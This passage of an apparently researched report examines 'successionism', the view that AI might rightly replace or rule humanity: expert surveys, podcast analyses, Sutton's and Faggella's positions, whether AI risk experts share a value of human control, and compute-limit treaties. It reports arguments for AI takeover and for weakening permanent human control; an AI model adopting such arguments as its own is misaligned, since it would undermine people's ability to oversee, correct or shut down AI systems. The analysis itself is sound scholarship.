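The argument from consent supports humanity's right to decide its future collectively, and it counts against permanent human rule. If humanity as a whole freely chose a handover, successionists would no longer be giving away what belongs to others. A rule that humans must govern forever would also bind later people without their consent.

Uncertainty supports operational control for as long as people can't judge a successor. It also supports collective self-determination, because people who keep the power to decide can act on what they learn. It could support permanent human rule only if it could never be resolved. Someone might argue that no test will ever show whether a machine is conscious, but that claim about the limits of science needs its own defence.

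Denying that there is a cosmic standpoint removes one reason for handing the future to AI, that the universe would be better for it, but doesn't give a reason to refuse. If value depends on what matters to people, and people came to care more about an AI's flourishing than about staying in charge, no higher standard would make them wrong.

Partiality comes closest to supporting permanent human rule. A person loyal to humanity may want humans in charge for the same reason that people want their nation to govern itself, however well a neighbour would govern it. But wanting one's own kind to flourish is different from wanting it to rule, and many patriots accept treaties and foreign courts that can overrule their government. Partiality justifies permanent human rule only if no later generation could reasonably prefer to share power or give it up. People living now cannot know that about generations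 who may grow up alongside AIs and love some of them.

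## How many AI experts hold successionist views?

Nobody knows what share of AI experts would accept or welcome succession. Most people who have judged it from conversations describe a small minority with some influential members, though one thinks many AI safety researchers hold a conditional form of the view. No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers, AI safety researchers or the public whether it would be acceptable for AI to take humanity's place.

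The best substitutes for a direct survey are surveys that asked AI researchers other questions. A study of podcast interviews covers arguments about succession, but it is weaker evidence because its speakers are not a sample of experts. Personal impressions address the question most directly but are the weakest evidence, because nobody can check whom they are based on.

### Surveys of AI researchers

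*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to surveying the right people. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again, but few changed their minds.

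None of the nine statements concerns succession. Field based them on the most common objections to AI safety in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, so the objection that AI deserves to replace us can't have been common in those interviews. This is only weak evidence that the view is rare, because the interviewer asked about risk, not about whether AI should replace us.

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off AIs that misbehave, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

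Field's results suggest that people who think AI will be uncontrollable are less inclined to accept its rule. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent wanted more caution. Those who thought nobody should ever build AI better at science than the best human scientists were very doubtful about the off switch, giving it an average rating of 1.8 out of 5, while those who wanted such AI soon gave it 3.4.

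In the survey's best-known result, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, according to the abstract (the results section gives 77%). Agreeing does not imply wanting humans to stay in control, since Faggella is concerned about such risks and would still accept a worthy successor. The remaining 22% cannot be counted as successionists, because people had other reasons for not being concerned. Among all respondents, 42% thought AI that outperforms humans was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% thought people overstate catastrophic risks.

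A more relevant result may be that 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. Successionists who argue from the value of AI minds need this premise. AI safety researchers agreed with it more strongly than other respondents, averaging 4.29 out of 5 against 3.29 for academics, so they may be more open to the successionist argument than other experts. But Christiano pointed out that caring about an AI's welfare is not a reason to put it in charge of anything.

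Some successionists would fit neither cluster. Sutton expects AIs to have their own goals, as people who see AI as an agent do, but he considers fears about AI overblown, as people who see it as a tool do. Field doesn't report how many respondents combined these beliefs. Even that number would be a poor estimate of how many are successionists, because it would include people who expect AIs with their own goals to serve humanity willingly and leave out successionists who fear a bad successor.

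The survey also covers very few AI risk experts. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 9% of respondents worked on AI safety. That is at most ten people, and the group's averages are consistent with seven. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Had Field asked seven randomly chosen safety researchers about succession, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all seven would reject it even if 35% of safety researchers approved.

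Larger surveys don't include questions about succession either. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* describes a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers assigned probabilities to five kinds of outcome. On average they gave 24% to extremely good outcomes and 14% to extremely bad ones. These answers combine a forecast with a value judgement. Two researchers could both expect AI to run the world while people live in comfort, but one might call this extremely good and the other extremely bad.

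*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what their field should do. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided than outsiders may think. However, many of these experts considered a takeover by misaligned AI the main threat, so their disagreement about strategy does not suggest that they would accept one.

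### Arguments in podcast interviews

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what people say when they discuss AI at length. They used transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests have included Yudkowsky, Amodei and Verdon. A revision from September 2026 covers all but two of the first 493 episodes. Their method relies on three AI models and has five steps:

1. Two models separately summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and another model merges their summaries.
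2. The models break each summary down into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises that the guest left unstated. They label each premise by type, for example as a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement.
3. They classify each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. They pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and look for the point where the reasoning first diverges.
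5. They group similar arguments and count the speakers who made each one.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with the summaries, not the recordings, so they could not catch mistakes in the summaries.

One group of arguments is about whether AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. The table lists the arguments in that group most relevant to succession, and a related one about extinction.

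| Argument | Side | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | Pessimistic | 6 |
| AI carries life from Earth into space, even if biological humans die | Optimistic | 4 |
| Futures with people, machines or hybrids are not inherently threatening | Optimistic | 3 |
| Machines outlast biological humans over cosmic time | Pessimistic | 2 |
| Extinction caused by AI is less bad than extinction caused by biological threats | Optimistic | 1 |

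Six speakers predicted that AI would become a successor species, but the models classified this argument as pessimistic, so it looks more like a warning than an endorsement. The optimistic arguments come closer to approval, and at most eight speakers made them, or fewer if anyone made more than one.

Even these arguments don't show that a speaker wants AI to replace people. Someone can be glad that machines could carry on life from Earth if humans died out, without hoping that humans die out. The speaker who thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological threat might still have considered both terrible.

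These counts can't be converted into a percentage of experts. Fridman chose his guests, many of whom don't work on AI, and a guest who never discussed succession may still have a view on it. Truong and colleagues also compared only optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, so their comparison would miss calm acceptance of succession if it was classed as neutral.

Their findings about values are more informative. In the original analysis of extinction risk, moral premises made up about 15% of all premises but only about 1% of the points where the reasoning first diverged. The revision found a smaller gap in the same direction. The guests therefore disagreed mainly about what AI will do, which fits with successionism being rare among them. But people debating whether AI will kill everyone seldom discuss whether that would be bad, so a disagreement about it could go unnoticed.

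### Impressions from inside the field

Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies the culture of AI in San Francisco, spoke off the record with a number of researchers at leading AI companies, spending about an hour with each. She asked how they expected AI to affect the world. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and produces a podcast, she said that many hoped AI would cure diseases and free people from work, and that many thought someone else would build it if they didn't.

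Sun has also met people with what she calls "successionist-lite" views, which she considers "more niche". She doesn't think these views are common in the AI laboratories, but she has heard them from influential people, in casual conversation rather than in her interviews. A man at a conference workshop told her he worried about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge after AI had overtaken them. Another man said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

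The man at the workshop expressed a preference for rule by AI, while the other man expressed an interest, which is compatible with wanting humans to be safe. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that such remarks might be posturing. Sun agreed that people in the industry exaggerate, but she thinks jokes let them say what they feel unable to say seriously.

David A. Price reached a similar judgement in his 2025 essay on the "cheerful apocalyptics". An extract on Slashdot calls their view "a niche position in the AI world" with influential believers. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes Price as saying that he used to divide AI leaders into optimists, who thought aligning AI would be no problem, and doomers, who wanted to call a halt, until he met people who asked what the big deal was. Field's clusters resemble Price's optimists and doomers, but none of Field's statements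 could have identified this third group.

Panickssery's impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently aligned AI does not necessarily contradict Sun or Price, because she is describing a different group of people and a different question. Suppose that 3 in 100 safety researchers would be content with whatever AI prevailed, and that another 30 would accept a successor that had proved wise and kind. Price could fairly call the first view niche, and Panickssery would still be right that a large fraction would accept an aligned successor.

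Panickssery's wording is also ambiguous. A researcher might agree to replacement by a "sufficiently aligned" AI because he assumes that such an AI would replace people only if they wanted it to, in which case he would be endorsing humanity's right to choose. Another might mean that the AI should take over whenever it could create more value, whatever people wanted. Panickssery doesn't say how many people she has in mind, and because she opposes succession, she may remember the colleagues who disagree with her better than those who don't.

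People on internet forums also repeat an estimate of 5–10%. It deserves no weight unless someone can identify who was asked and what the question was. If it came from one researcher's memory of conversations, for example, it would be the same kind of evidence as Sun's, even though it includes a number.

### Why visible opinions may mislead

Successionists are hard to count, and the attention they get is a poor guide to their numbers. Sutton and Page attract attention because they are eminent and their views are startling, whereas newspapers would not report that a thousand researchers want humans to stay in control. Attendance at events about succession is no better a guide. People from major AI laboratories went to Faggella's symposium in New York, but some may have gone out of curiosity or to argue.

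Social pressure can also hide or exaggerate successionist views. An employee who would welcome rule by AI might keep quiet in public to avoid embarrassing her employer, but tell Sun on condition of anonymity. She might also exaggerate her views at a party where recklessness is fashionable. The AI safety field attracts people who want to prevent human extinction, so the keenest successionists may never join it, while researchers who would accept only a worthy successor have good reasons to join.

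Surveys also have selection problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers may have been biased towards alarm. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer than sceptics.

Uneven response rates matter especially when a view is rare and few people respond. Suppose that 5% of experts are successionists. If successionists are twice as likely as others to answer a survey, they will make up about 9.5% of the respondents. If they are half as likely, they will make up about 2.6%. A larger sample wouldn't correct either error.

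### A survey that would answer the question

A useful survey would have to separate predicting succession from approving of it, and approval of one kind of succession from approval of another. Respondents could begin by imagining a future in which AI systems make the most important decisions and humans can't take that power back. They would then answer these questions, using a scale from very bad to very good where the question asks for one:

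1. How likely is this to happen by 2100?
2. If it happened and humans went on living in comfort, how good or bad would that be?
3. Suppose instead that humans had died out peacefully because people chose not to have children, and that the AIs were conscious and flourishing. How good or bad would that be?
4. How would your answer change if nobody knew whether the AIs were conscious?
5. Suppose that flourishing, conscious AIs had taken power by killing most people. How good or bad would that be?
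6. If large majorities in every country voted to hand power permanently to an AI that experts considered wise and kind, should the handover go ahead?
7. May a company build an AI that would take this power if humanity has not agreed to it?
8. Would it be wrong for humanity to refuse forever to create such a successor?
9. Should humans keep final authority over AI forever, however good AI becomes?
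10. Should people be able to interrupt or shut down every AI system in use today?

Someone who approved even of AIs that killed most people would be the most extreme kind of successionist. Someone who approved of a peaceful end, but only if the AIs were conscious, would be closer to Faggella or Rees. Someone who would respect the worldwide vote but forbid the company to act alone supports collective self-determination, whether or not they would vote for the handover. The last two questions would distinguish support for permanent human rule from support for operational control.

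Wording could affect the answers. Field notes that some earlier surveys found answers sensitive to how the question defined advanced AI. A survey could test this by asking half of the respondents about "AI systems" and the other half about "humanity's artificial descendants". If the second group approved much more often, many people's opinions would depend on Moravec's comparison with children rather than on their beliefs about the machines.

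The survey would need separate samples of AI researchers and of people who work on AI safety, since Panickssery's impression concerns only the latter. If 5% of a large group held successionist views, researchers would need about 460 responses from that group to estimate the share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. They could also pay a random sample of the people who ignored the first invitation to take the survey. If these people gave different answers, the researchers would know that the original respondents were unrepresentative.

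Some respondents might still hide their views. One remedy is to have each person privately flip a coin before a yes-or-no question, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular yes reflects the person's view. If a share *y* of people say yes, the true share is 2*y* − 1, so 53% saying yes would imply that 6% hold the view. But the coin flips add a lot of noise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so a result of 6% would be hard to tell from zero. A plain anonymous questionnaire would be more precise if people trusted it enough to be honest.

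## Does the dissent defeat the claim?

One dissenting expert defeats the claim that all AI experts want humans to stay in control. The claim about AI risk experts is narrower, and whether it holds depends on who counts as one, how closely they have to agree, and what kind of human control counts as the shared value.

### Whether Sutton is an AI risk expert

Sutton knows a great deal about how machines come to pursue goals, a subject that worries many risk researchers. But he works on making AI more capable, not on preventing severe harms from it.

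He would still belong under some broad definitions. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) likened AI researchers in general to the expert communities that developed norms for nuclear weapons and chlorofluorocarbons. In autumn 2019 they invited 3,030 people with papers at two leading AI conferences to take a survey, and 524 completed at least part of it.

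The survey doesn't suggest that support for human control unites a group this broad. While 68% of respondents wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have a higher priority, someone can want that without valuing human control. Respondents gave less importance than the American public did to making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. They objected more readily to weapons that can kill without a human decision, and 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on them. But people can object to such weapons because they kill, regardless of who controls them.

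Haas called a group this broad a profession. If Sutton counts as a member on that basis, the claim about human control is false, but only because it is being applied to people who probably never shared a single value.

### The danger of a circular definition

The easiest way to exclude Sutton is to say that nobody who rejects human control can be an AI risk expert. But the claim would then be true by definition, and would tell us nothing about what researchers in the field believe. It would remain true even if all of them became successionists, because none of them would then count as experts.

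It is easy to make this mistake with Haas's framework. Haas wrote that members of an epistemic community share a worldview "by definition", and he suggested identifying members by checking whether the key variables and equations in their models agree. This works well for his purpose, which was to find out whether a group with certain beliefs influenced governments. But it can't show whether experts share a belief, because it uses their beliefs to decide who counts as a member.

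Definitions of the field can cause the same problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes the field's mission as preventing certain harmful outcomes and gives loss of human control over advanced AI as its example. If only people who accept that mission counted as members of the field, the definition would already contain the value the claim is about.

Another option is to define members by what they fear. Tech Policy Press distinguishes the AI safety community from people who are merely unsure about AI's effects by its more detailed and dire concerns, including that AI will end humanity. This test excludes Sutton mainly because he thinks the danger is small, which is a disagreement about facts. But Moravec expected humans to disappear and was cheerful about it, so the test would exclude him because of his values, which makes it partly circular.

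A definition of the group is circular if it would exclude a researcher just because she stopped believing that humans should stay in control, even though her job, publications and forecasts had not changed.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a definition that passes this check. On this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. They find the definition simple and appealing, though in tension with the way many researchers and organisations in the field talk about AI safety. Sutton's work on an architecture for superintelligence wouldn't count as AI safety, and neither would the same work by someone who wanted humans to rule forever.

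The definition isn't perfectly neutral, because people disagree about what counts as a harm. Some would call a peaceful, voluntary handover to AI progress. But this disagreement will rarely affect who meets the definition, since research on preventing AI from killing people or seizing power by force qualifies under either view.

Haas also described ways of finding members that depend less on what they believe, such as looking for names that recur on the delegation lists of intergovernmental meetings, or for people who draft background reports and brief diplomats. For AI, the closest equivalents are texts such as the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore research priorities. Bengio contributed to both, while Sutton did not contribute to the Singapore document. This evidence is useful, but it still depends partly on people's values, because organisers can invite those who agree with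 them.

Sutton's work therefore makes him an AI expert but not an AI risk expert, regardless of his opinion of human control. Excluding him helps the claim less than it may seem to, because Christiano, Bostrom, Carlsmith and Rees have all worked on severe risks, and none of them demands that humans rule forever.

### What Ahmed and colleagues found the community values

Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community more loosely than Haas does, requiring only clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. To learn how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself, they studied four of its activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions.

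They use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how people join the community. She joins a student group that reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and humanity's future, and looks for a career where she can do the most good. She then takes a job at a company that builds large language models and reads safety papers in her spare time. By that point the community has influenced several of her main decisions, though she has never formally joined it.

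Ahmed and colleagues trace three core ideas that brought this community together:

- **Effective altruism**, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources people have.
- **Existential risk**, the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.
- **AI safety**, the effort to make AI systems less harmful.

They also stress the influence of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. Human control is not one of the three core ideas and does not follow from them. An effective altruist who gives every being's welfare equal weight might prefer a successor whose members lived much better lives. Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows AI to be what survives. Someone could accept all these ideas and still share Christiano's interest in which AIs would make good successors.

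Human control might be missing from the list because members take it for granted. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* connects the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable. People who fear domination by machines want some kind of human control. But they might accept the authority of an AI that people had chosen and could trust, as people who hate tyranny can accept a judge's ruling.

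Ahmed and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a community with shared values exists, but not that human control is the value that unites it. They also deliberately leave out the AI ethics community, the researchers and activists who concentrate on harms that AI already causes. These people might want human control for different reasons, for example so that someone refused a loan by a computer can appeal to a person.

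### How much agreement Haas requires

Haas did not say what share of a community's members must hold its values. Read strictly, his definition requires all of them to, because sharing the values is part of being a member. The intense debates he expected among members were about the knowledge base. Disagreement over how soon an AI could escape control is a debate of this kind, but disagreement over whether its escape would matter is not.

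On the strict reading, the community is unanimous by definition, because anyone who rejects the shared value stops being a member. A more informative test is to remove the dissenters and see who remains. Haas wrote that members of a "prevailing" community become strong actors as governments ask for their advice, which suggests that such a community can have rivals. He also observed that the communities in the special issue were fairly small. A community can therefore lose some experts and still be the one governments turn to, if it keeps enough of the people who understand the problem best.

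Excluding Sutton from the community would change little, because he neither does risk research nor signs the field's joint warnings. Excluding everyone who would accept some kind of successor would be much more damaging, because it would also exclude Bostrom. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* credits him with first describing alignment as a preventive agenda, separate from the effort to make AI more capable. A definition of the community that excludes him for questioning permanent human rule is probably wrong.

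Later scholarship offers limited help with the question of degree. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept of epistemic communities had not evolved much beyond the 1992 special issue, and that most studies had focused narrowly on groups of scientists. Two cases in the special issue show how communities dealt with dissent, but two are too few to establish a general rule.

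### Dissent over nuclear weapons and ozone

Adler describes the American experts who promoted nuclear arms control as several factions that had common ground against shared rivals. He presents the case as evidence about how much coherence an epistemic community needs.

These experts came to support arms control for different reasons. The economists among them treated strategy in a formal, detached way that some writers found almost inhuman. The engineer Jerome Wiesner, who advised President Eisenhower, was more influenced by an official study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. The study convinced him that a major war would kill an enormous number of people however much the country spent on defence.

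Arms controllers wanted to make a world with nuclear weapons less likely to destroy itself, and their rivals disagreed with them in opposite directions. In 1946 William Borden had already argued that a country could use nuclear weapons to win a war, mainly by attacking military targets, while Bernard Brodie wrote that same year that the main purpose of the armed forces must now be to avert wars. Peace campaigners thought arms control asked for too little, because they wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons altogether.

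Yet Adler reports that some scientists who generally favoured disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. The arms controllers' ideas became the American government's basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The experts acted together on a policy without agreeing about whether nuclear weapons should exist in the long run.

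The dissent over ozone was different. In his own article for the special issue, Haas studied a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who worked to restrict chlorofluorocarbons. Some scientists doubted that the chemicals were dangerous. James Lovelock, who first measured them across the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. In 1975 the British scientist Richard Scorer attacked the theory of ozone loss on an American tour that the industry paid for. Neither man stopped the community for good, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

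Haas notes in his introduction that atmospheric scientists employed by a company kept their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with its immediate economic needs. A shared standard of evidence therefore united some scientists who had different employers. But Lovelock and Scorer disputed whether the chemicals did serious harm, not whether people deserved protection from ultraviolet radiation. The closest equivalent to a successionist would have been a chemist who accepted the whole theory and thought that bacteria able to survive the radiation deserved to replace people.

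The ozone case therefore shows that a community can survive disagreement about causes, and Sutton's claim that AI fears are overblown is a disagreement of this kind. The case offers little evidence about whether a community can survive disagreement over who should control the future. Arms control is a better comparison for that, because its supporters disagreed about the world they ultimately wanted. Faggella and advocates of permanent human rule would disagree in the same way if they formed an alliance.

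The comparison has a weakness, though. Arms controllers and disarmers disagreed about which weapons people should keep, but both wanted people to survive and keep running their own affairs. Successionists and their opponents may disagree about whether people should keep running their own affairs at all, so AI risk experts need to share more than support for the same temporary policy.

### Which kind of control the experts share

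The table below compares eight people whose views on succession or control are public. It includes people with very different views, so it cannot show how common each view is. "Implied" marks an inference from a person's other statements, and "mixed" means their statements support different views.

| Person | Recognised AI expertise | Work on AI risk | Attitude to succession | Operational control | Collective self-determination | Permanent human rule |
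|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award | Leads the International AI Safety Report | Opposes it | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award | Signs and gives public warnings | Warns against a takeover | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Paul Christiano | Helped develop training on human feedback | Researches alignment | Would accept a good successor | Implied | Not stated | No |
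| Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher who studies AI | Wrote a report on power-seeking AI | Hopes for a wiser civilisation | Implied | Implied | Leaves open |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher who studies AI | Wrote *Superintelligence* | Prefers sharing to replacement | Implied | Mixed | No |
| Martin Rees | Cosmologist | Co-founded CSER | Would welcome conscious successors | Implied | Mixed | No |
| Daniel Faggella | Market researcher and podcaster | Campaigns for coordination | Wants a worthy successor | Yes, for now | Implied | No |
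| Richard Sutton | Turing Award | None | Welcomes it | Mixed | Mixed | No |

Nobody in the table clearly endorses permanent human rule, and five people reject it. Excluding Faggella, who lacks recognised technical expertise, and Sutton, who does not work on risk, still leaves Christiano, Bostrom and Rees. Bengio and Hinton have signed statements that contain no call for permanent human rule. Some AI risk experts may well believe in it, but it cannot be a value they all share.

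Operational control has much more support. Everyone in the table who works on AI risk supports it or has said things that imply they do. The evidence for Bostrom, Rees and Christiano is that they support research on making AI beneficial or aligned. Even Sutton would restrict the autonomy of some systems.

Such wide agreement on operational control doesn't show that the experts share the same goals, because most of them want control in order to protect something else. Surgeons, similarly, agree on washing their hands because they all value their patients' health. In Haas's scheme, an agreement that people should be able to switch off AI systems is closer to a common policy enterprise than to a principled belief. It may still be enough for the experts to act together, as the arms controllers did.

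Collective self-determination is a better candidate for a principled belief, because people can value deciding their own future for its own sake. It also requires that people agree to the future they get, which some people reject. Moravec was content for the future to arrive without that agreement, and someone who accepted Shiller's view that we have a duty to replace humanity would have a reason to ignore a vote against doing so.

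No AI risk expert in the table rejects collective self-determination, but the evidence that they support it is weaker than the evidence that they support operational control. Bengio and Hinton support it by signing a statement that nobody should build superintelligence without public support. Carlsmith's hope for a wiser civilisation implies that people should think before they decide. Christiano's article on good successors discusses which AIs deserve power, but not who may give it to them.

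Bostrom and Rees are harder to place, because an AI that carried out people's idealised wishes might never consult those people, and Rees's pioneers on Mars could make a choice that affects everyone. But neither man has said that a few people have the right to hand over humanity's future against most people's will.

The claim therefore fails if it means permanent human rule. It holds if it means operational control, though the agreement is mostly about means. It has also survived so far as a claim about collective self-determination, but that version could fail if several respected risk researchers said that a laboratory may hand power to a good enough AI without asking anyone. Panickssery's impression of her colleagues is too ambiguous to show whether many of them would say this.

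### Whether the dissent comes from outside

Defenders of the claim can argue that successionists are outside critics of the risk community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, away from academia. Sutton, Moravec and Schmidhuber became known for work outside that ecosystem. Sutton also rejects the community's view of the danger, so he disagrees with it about facts as well as values. On this view, he resembles Borden, who believed that countries could win nuclear wars. That belief made Borden a rival of the arms controllers, so his dissent did not show that they disagreed among themselves.

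This describes Sutton fairly, but defenders cannot use it to dismiss him. Haas thought professional pedigree and tests of validity help keep outsiders from joining an epistemic community or influencing policy debates. Sutton has as strong a pedigree as anyone in AI. Transformer also notes that reinforcement learning took formal shape in universities, so risk researchers who study how AI agents acquire goals depend partly on work Sutton helped to do. Faggella, by contrast, shares many of the community's worries but has no comparable pedigree.

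Defenders could say instead that Sutton's judgement about risk does not meet the community's standards of evidence. But those standards are still developing. In a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person coded all the papers, and ten is too few for a precise estimate. Still, researchers whose claims are rarely checked independently should be slow to exclude a critic for lacking evidence.

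The community's boundary is also hard to draw. Ahmed and colleagues describe its members as spread across the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. A safety researcher may share an office with a colleague who builds more capable AI, or do both jobs herself. She still belongs to the community if she decides that a worthy successor would be welcome.

Christiano, Bostrom and Rees are the best reason not to call all the dissent external, because they have helped to build the study of AI risk. Their dissent is conditional, since each would accept only some successors. Defenders can treat Sutton as an outsider without weakening their claim, but if they also excluded these three, they would be choosing members by their values, which would make the definition circular again.

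An expert who dissents from within a field can still give reliable advice. Haas cites C. Everett Koop, an American surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. A risk researcher who hoped for a worthy successor could similarly report honestly on whether people could still shut down a particular AI. Her hope would become a problem if she thought this AI was worthy and understated the danger so that others would let it take power.

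## What the disagreement changes for international cooperation

Jasmine Sun, the writer who has met people with "successionist-lite" views, thinks these views hold back AI policy. In her 80,000 Hours interview, which Qureshi recorded on 4 June 2026, she said it is "very hard to move forward policy action" when people disagree about basic ideas. She named three: that humans should stay in control of governments, that people can decide which technologies to build, and that discussion of AI should centre on what happens to people.

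Successionists differ on which parts of this list they reject. Faggella would one day give up human control of governments, but he campaigns for controls on AI because he thinks people can choose what to build. Many people who are not successionists doubt that people have this choice, and Sun found this fatalism much more common inside AI companies than successionist views. Fatalism may hold policy back more than successionism does, since a treaty is pointless if nobody can prevent what it forbids.

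### How a minority view could affect policy

Sun gives no example of a law or treaty that failed because someone wanted AI to take over. Her claim is more convincing if the beliefs of a few people can change what governments do. They could plausibly do so through divided advice, recruitment, company decisions and lobbying.

Governments receive divided advice about AI, but Sutton and Bengio's public disagreement is largely about how dangerous AI is. A minister who opposes regulation can quote Sutton's remark that fear of AI is exaggerated, and has no reason to mention that Sutton also expects AI to take power from people. Even when experts agree, they can lose control of how politicians use their advice. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) warns that policymakers can co-opt independent expertise, reframe it or blame it.

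According to Sun, young researchers' career choices matter a great deal because so few people can build the most advanced AI. A friend at Berkeley told her that about half of her doctoral cohort had decided to graduate early to join AI companies. Sun thinks many people make such moves because they fear ending up poor and powerless once AI does most of the work. She also thinks the insult "doomer" discourages young people from doing cautious work. Neither example involves anyone who wants AI to replace humanity.

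Personal beliefs can change what companies do, too. Sun cites the investor Luke Nosek, who believed artificial general intelligence was possible and so backed DeepMind when other venture capitalists refused. The closest example involving successionism is Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because of his quarrel with Page. If that is true, Page's view changed the industry by provoking Musk, who rejected it.

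At least one senior executive has openly rejected succession. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

The evidence that lobbying affects the debate is better, but lobbyists have more persuasive arguments than succession. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies warning about competition with China in newspaper advertisements and white papers. Before he joined Meta, Wang told President Trump in a public message that America must win the AI war. Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Sun adds that "doomer" has been an extremely effective insult in Washington, where Andreessen and the investor David Sacks have helped link AI safety with "woke" politics. Even people who want humans to rule forever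 can make all of these arguments, which appeal to national power and party loyalty.

### Allies with different values

Conditional successionists and defenders of human control both want to avoid a hasty or irreversible handover. Most of them also have reason to want international governance, because a company or country that fears losing a race may take risks it would otherwise refuse. The table compares their policy demands with those of Sutton and the accelerationists. "Implied" marks an inference from a person's other statements.

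| | Prevent a hasty handover | International governance | Limit on training advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Hinton | Yes | Yes | Implied, until AI is safe and the public accepts it |
| Supporters of permanent human rule | Yes | Implied | Implied, with no end for AI that could rule |
| Faggella | Yes | Yes | Implied, until a worthy successor is possible |
| Sutton | Advises against resisting succession | Prefers decentralised cooperation | No |
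| Verdon | Implied no | Implied no | Implied no |
| Andreessen | Thinks AI will stay under its owners' control | Opposes restrictive rules | Implied no |

A person's view of succession is a poor guide to the policies they support. Faggella and Sutton would both accept an AI successor, yet they disagree about whether to slow AI down. Bengio and Andreessen also disagree about slowing it down, although both want people to control AI. A negotiator seeking support for a treaty would learn more by asking experts how dangerous an AI race is than by asking whether they would accept an AI successor.

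### A verified limit on training

A proposed limit on how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system would test this alliance. The United States, China and other countries would agree on a maximum number of calculations for one training run and declare their large data centres and stocks of advanced chips. Inspectors would check these declarations against chip sales, electricity use, satellite images and perhaps records stored on the chips. Anyone who wanted to exceed the limit would need joint approval.

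Inspectors could concentrate on large sites because small ones would take too long. If a training run needs *C* calculations and uses *N* chips, each capable of *r* calculations a second and busy for a fraction *u* of the time, it takes:

*t = C / (N × r × u)*

Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ calculations and each chip can do 10¹⁵ a second but averages 40% of that. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 290 days, while one with 1,000 chips would need about 79 years. But if researchers found a way to train an equally capable system with a tenth of the calculations, countries would have to lower the limit or accept more dangerous systems beneath it.

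Bengio and Hinton have reason to support such a limit, because it would help to enforce the conditions in the superintelligence statement they signed. It would also give Christiano more time for research on aligned AI and Carlsmith more time for humanity to become wiser. Rees already favours restricting some technologies on Earth. Faggella would have reason to support the limit as protection against an unworthy successor. Bostrom's arithmetic about delay supports a limit that makes AI safer, but it also implies that a limit nobody could ever lift would lose a great deal of value.

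Sutton opposes limits on computing power as part of his argument against centralised control. Verdon would object because they slow the growth of intelligence. Andreessen would object because he doesn't think AI could escape its owners and expects delay to cause deaths. Better evidence that AI can escape might change Andreessen's mind, since he wants people to benefit, but it would give Verdon much less reason to change his.

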